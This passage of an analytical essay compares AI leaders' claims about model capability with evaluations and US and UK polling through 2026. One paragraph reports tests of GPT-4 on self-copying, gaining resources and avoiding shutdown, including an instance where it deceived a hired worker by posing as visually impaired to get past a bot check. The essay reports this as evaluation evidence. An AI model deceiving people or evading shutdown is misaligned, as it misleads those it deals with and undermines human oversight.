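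The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Readers also cannot check much of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

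Anthropic's formal safety reports were more reassuring than its chief executive's essays. In August, the company's public report said that AI had significantly increased research speed but not yet doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

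The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats such acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report's staff survey was small and badly framed. So in 2026 a claim that existing models were still below a dangerous level could be weaker than it looked, even from the company that warned most about them.

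Sceptics made the opposite error and expected too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### Whether GPT-4 was a limited tool

The evaluations of GPT-4 mostly support what Altman told senators in 2023. OpenAI's safety report for the model, published that March, describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The center found an early version ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, though it could handle some of the individual steps. In one test, it pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots.

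OpenAI tested the biological danger in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study it published in January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students worked on tasks involved in making a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Average accuracy, scored out of ten, was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant. A study of this size would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one.

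Such tests show what a few people could get a model to do in a limited time. Amodei admitted at the Council that developers don't truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Users found better ways to work with GPT-4 after its release, but no public evidence suggests that it could act alone for long or guide a novice to a weapon.

The evaluations showed less than Altman's description implied, because they tested for extreme abilities, while the senators in 2023 asked mostly about false statements, election propaganda and lost jobs. A model can cause those harms without extreme abilities, and as Marcus had argued, some of them come directly from its weaknesses. The evidence therefore supported leaving GPT-4 out of a licensing scheme for dangerous abilities, but not out of rules on accuracy or disclosure.

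### The best and worst of late-2026 models

By the end of 2026, how capable a model looked depended heavily on how one tested it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

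Epoch AI's standard is high, and its staff both set and graded the tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, instead uses 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86 percent. The sensitivity to rephrasing that Hassabis criticised in 2025 therefore remained, in a milder form. Of the remaining errors, 73 percent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

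A small error rate grows quickly when a model has to be right several times in a row. If a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly and its errors are independent, then:

five in a row: 0.97⁵ ≈ 86 percent

twenty in a row: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 percent

A model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, so real errors are not independent. The Google researchers also started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, it shows how a model that impresses people who try it once can disappoint a firm that relies on it all day.

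METR's task lengths show the same gap. They usually refer to tasks that a model completes half the time, but METR also publishes a figure for 80 percent reliability, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. For Claude Opus 4.6, the task length is about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent. A company could advertise the longer figure and a critic could cite the shorter one, and both would be accurate.

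Anthropic found something similar when it tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose the next step. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher's step had been a good one, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Yet on a narrow task with a clear score, making training code run faster, Mythos achieved a speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

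Which figure a legislator should use depends on the harm. Someone who relies on a model for medical or legal advice needs it to be right nearly every time, so its worst performance matters most. An attacker can try again after a failure. If a model breaks into a system in only 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

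A model can be unreliable at hacking and still be dangerous, so its average score on office work offers little reassurance. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. This makes Amodei's September warning about the internet more credible but does not confirm it, because taking over much of the internet would mean defeating many different systems whose owners fight back. The earliest date he gave is March 2027.

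## What the public came to believe

Few voters read model evaluations, so most judge AI by the chatbots they use, the news, and perhaps what company leaders like Altman and Amodei tell them. Poll questions often mix three beliefs: what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, and whether the government should act. The leaders' message was about the first two, so its effect on support for regulation would depend on what people concluded from those beliefs.

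### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

The most useful American survey series measures the general mood about AI rather than any one of these beliefs. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results through the survey of June 22–28, 2026, which sampled 3,488 adults.

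| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the summer of 2023. GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause, Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction all fell within those months. The leaders' warnings may have contributed, but the series can't distinguish their effect from that of the products or the news coverage.

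The next three years are more informative. Public concern stayed within two points, even though Altman went from asking for licences to calling prior approval disastrous, and Amodei went from forecasting dangers to saying they had arrived. If the leaders had much influence on the public's general mood, concern should have changed more. But the latest survey came before the attack on Hugging Face and the call for a slowdown.

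Although total concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. A message that everyone heard would not easily explain both changes. Fear for jobs probably explains part of the rise among adults under 30, since the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. It can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 50 to 64 also came to expect more job losses, yet their concern fell.

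Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depended on the wording. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both offered a middle option, only 9 percent gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac University found that 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm and 55 percent expected the reverse.

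Wording matters even more for extinction. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that began in late May 2026, only 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but that is a much weaker belief than thinking extinction likely. Because the questions differed, the three figures should not be read as a trend.

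### What AI can do now and what it will do by 2030

In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published on October 16, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked two groups about AI's present and future abilities. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 American adults between August 11 and 23, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, from every department, between August 9 and 12. Both groups were asked to estimate when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, ignoring whether any employer would use it. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

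The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. Among the responding staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

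The public figure is softer than it looks. 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the study, explains that the public could answer "don't know" and the staff could not. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the public did so, and the researchers left them out. Counting them as people who did not expect the discovery would lower the 39 percent:

0.39 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 34 percent

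0.39 × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 31 percent

Morning Consult also used an online panel that anyone can join. Roser excluded such panels from his comparison because they can produce large errors. He cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent in Pew's random sample. Morning Consult weighted its results by age, education and income, but this does not fully correct the problem. Still, such errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 52 points.

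The staff are not neutral judges either. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of the staff stand to gain if the company succeeds. But they use the strongest models every day, and forecasts of fast progress have so far been more accurate than forecasts of slow progress, even though the leaders' dates were often wrong. The staff's views therefore deserve more weight on where AI is heading than on how many years it will take to get there.

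These results complicate OpenAI's complaint of November 2025 that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. By August 2026 the public rated current AI about as highly as Anthropic's staff did, so the claim that models were limited tools had not obviously lowered the public's rating. OpenAI's complaint better fits how people used AI. Among adults who used it at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. The two groups seem to disagree more about the technology than about its consequences. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong.

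Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, so there is no good trend to compare with this snapshot. Anthropic plans to repeat its late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, which should eventually help. For now, the nearest substitute is data on how many people have tried the products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 44 percent used ChatGPT, up from 18 percent in 2023, though the question's wording changed in the last year. About half of adults still used no chatbot, so much of the public was judging current AI without using the product that leaders most often described.

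Leaders had spent three years predicting much stronger models, but many people were still surprised when those models came. In a March 2026 poll, 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 percent said about as fast, and 8 percent said more slowly (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Outside experts provide a check on the views of Anthropic's staff and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

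Its definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

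People often quote those years without the assumption. The experts put a 50 percent chance on 2050 and a 75 percent chance on 2065, in both cases if AGI comes this century. To find the year with an even chance overall, one needs the point where:

0.80 × p = 0.50, so p = 0.625

That is halfway between the two, or about 2057. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers. It is still almost thirty years later than Altman's, who in 2025 thought AGI would probably arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Part of the difference comes from the word "every" in the panel's definition, since a system could transform most office work and still fail in a few occupations.

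The panel has also tended to expect too little of AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known tests. Panellists underestimated progress again during this survey. They forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

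The public's longer forecast looks worse. Its median year for a model that could do eight-hour tasks at the same reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The best result had just doubled from 1.5 to 3.1 hours in less than three weeks. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, which would happen in the autumn of 2027 even if the length doubled only once a year.

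Yet the public has at times expected fast progress. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, Americans' median forecasts were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. That same year, Altman told senators that AGI might take a long time. The survey answers are hard to interpret, because the public put AGI and human-level AI three years apart, though the terms mean nearly the same thing. People may have picked a small number because they were asked about a fashionable term. When the question was about the length of a software task, they had to think about work, and they expected much less progress.

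Only the institute's panel provides a trend, and it is short. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panel members how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Models improved between the two surveys, and among people who answered both, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

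### Whether the government should act

Americans favoured stricter rules before leaders began saying in 2026 that existing models required them. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, most still preferred them even if it meant giving up the lead to China. The wording changed, so the results do not measure a trend, but they make it unlikely that Amodei's June essay or the September appeal created the demand for stricter rules. The argument about China did much to lighten regulation in Washington, but these results suggest that it was less persuasive to voters.

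Support for regulation looks weaker when a survey question names the federal government and raises the possibility that rules can go too far. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41 percent of respondents nationwide thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27 percent thought it would go too far, and nearly a third chose neither. An earlier Pew Research Center comparison found that similar shares of the public (55 percent) and AI experts (57 percent) wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives.

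Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal probably due more to who was in the White House than to anything company leaders said. In the same survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, so the public was already receptive to a slowdown seven months before Amodei asked for one.

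What the public lacked was any sense of priority. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 points of the 27 percent who thought it likely:

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 percent

Voters who expected AI to end humanity were thus hardly more likely to make it a priority than voters in general. The 7 percent is rounded, but the rounding error is too small to conceal a large difference. A legislator who ignored AI in the spring of 2026 risked few votes, which may help explain why Congress passed so little legislation on it despite hearing so many warnings.

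There is less evidence on trends in Britain. The science ministry's current survey of attitudes to technology began in November 2025, so its results (DSIT, 2026) have no earlier year for comparison.

### Before and after September 12

If the leaders' joint call for a slowdown changed public opinion, polls taken just before and just after it should differ. Several pollsters reported rising worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18 to 21 poll in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed what YouGov described as a week of warnings. But some of this concern predated the call, since YouGov (2026) had already found in May that most Americans thought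 AI was moving too fast.

Morning Consult's repeat of the Anthropic questions is the best comparison, because the wording stayed the same and the dates fell on either side of the appeal. It questioned 7,613 adults from September 17 to 24. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Suppose that half of each sample answered about 2030, as in August, and that 21 percent of those did not know. That leaves roughly 4,300 answers in August and 3,000 in September, and the standard error of the change is:

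√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 4,300 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 1.2 points

A rise of five points is about four times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this was the largest change among many questions, and the largest change is always likely to be partly luck. The answers as a whole hardly changed. When the researchers fed them into an economic model, the median respondent's implied growth rate for 2030 rose from 5.4 to 5.6 percent.

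It is also doubtful that the leaders caused the rise. On September 6 OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which is directly relevant to whether AI can make discoveries. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation preceded Amodei's essay, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days before the leaders spoke, reported that his warning had 142 million views on X and had led many members of Congress to call for new rules. Axios added that Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years. If an employee of four months could get more attention than his chief executive, the public may respond more to what speakers give up by talking than to their rank.

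Surveys taken only afterwards can't show whether opinion changed. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of 42 out of 100 for October, from more than 7,300 adults, where low scores mean negative views, but there is no August score to compare it with. Daily polling would have been more useful. Morning Consult had drawn a separate sample on each of eight days in August. If pollsters had used the same method from September 5, researchers could have compared the days between Coxon's resignation and the leaders' appeal with the days after the appeal.

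### Experiments on the message

Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits, then asked them to rate how much various risks concerned them.

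Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or other immediate harms, which had worried them much more to begin with. June 2026 figures from the ONS (2026), Britain's national statistics office, are consistent with this. Most adults saw harms that existing products can cause as negative effects of AI: 81 percent named difficulty in telling whether news is fake, and 77 percent named the use of personal data without consent.

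The result is strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget present harms, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A participant can be very concerned about every risk on a list without having to choose between them, whereas a committee that spends a month on licences for future models has a month less for copyright. Jain's poll shows that even voters' ratings of risks can differ greatly from their rankings. To test for distraction in a legislature, researchers would have to make participants choose, for example by dividing a fixed number of hearing days or staff among risks. They would also need to repeat the message, because one set of headlines is much less exposure than three years of testimony, interviews and private meetings.

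Hoes and Gilardi compared warnings on different topics, not from different speakers, so their result doesn't show whether a warning is more or less persuasive when it comes from someone who sells the product. King's College London's British survey, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), found that nearly six in ten people agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That doesn't answer the question either. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and many may have feared for those jobs before Amodei mentioned them.

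Neither study tests the combined message that current models are limited and far more powerful ones are close. An experiment could test it by independently varying whether a statement describes current models as limited or already dangerous, whether it adds that much stronger ones are near, and whether it comes from a company chief or a university scientist. Participants would then estimate how well current models perform on tasks with known results and say how much they trusted the speaker. They would also say how much they support each of two laws, one covering products already on sale and one covering only later models. If the leaders' message works as its critics fear, it should lower support for the first law but not the second.

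Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of participants support a law and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of five points. The usual formula divides 2.8, a constant for that level of certainty, by the size of the change and squares the result. Finding out whether one claim has a different effect when the other accompanies it takes four times as many people:

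one claim: (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 participants

the two claims in combination: 4 × 3,100 ≈ 12,500 participants

A polling firm could recruit that many members of the public without much trouble, but the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators. Even if all of them took part, the experiment could miss an effect of that size.
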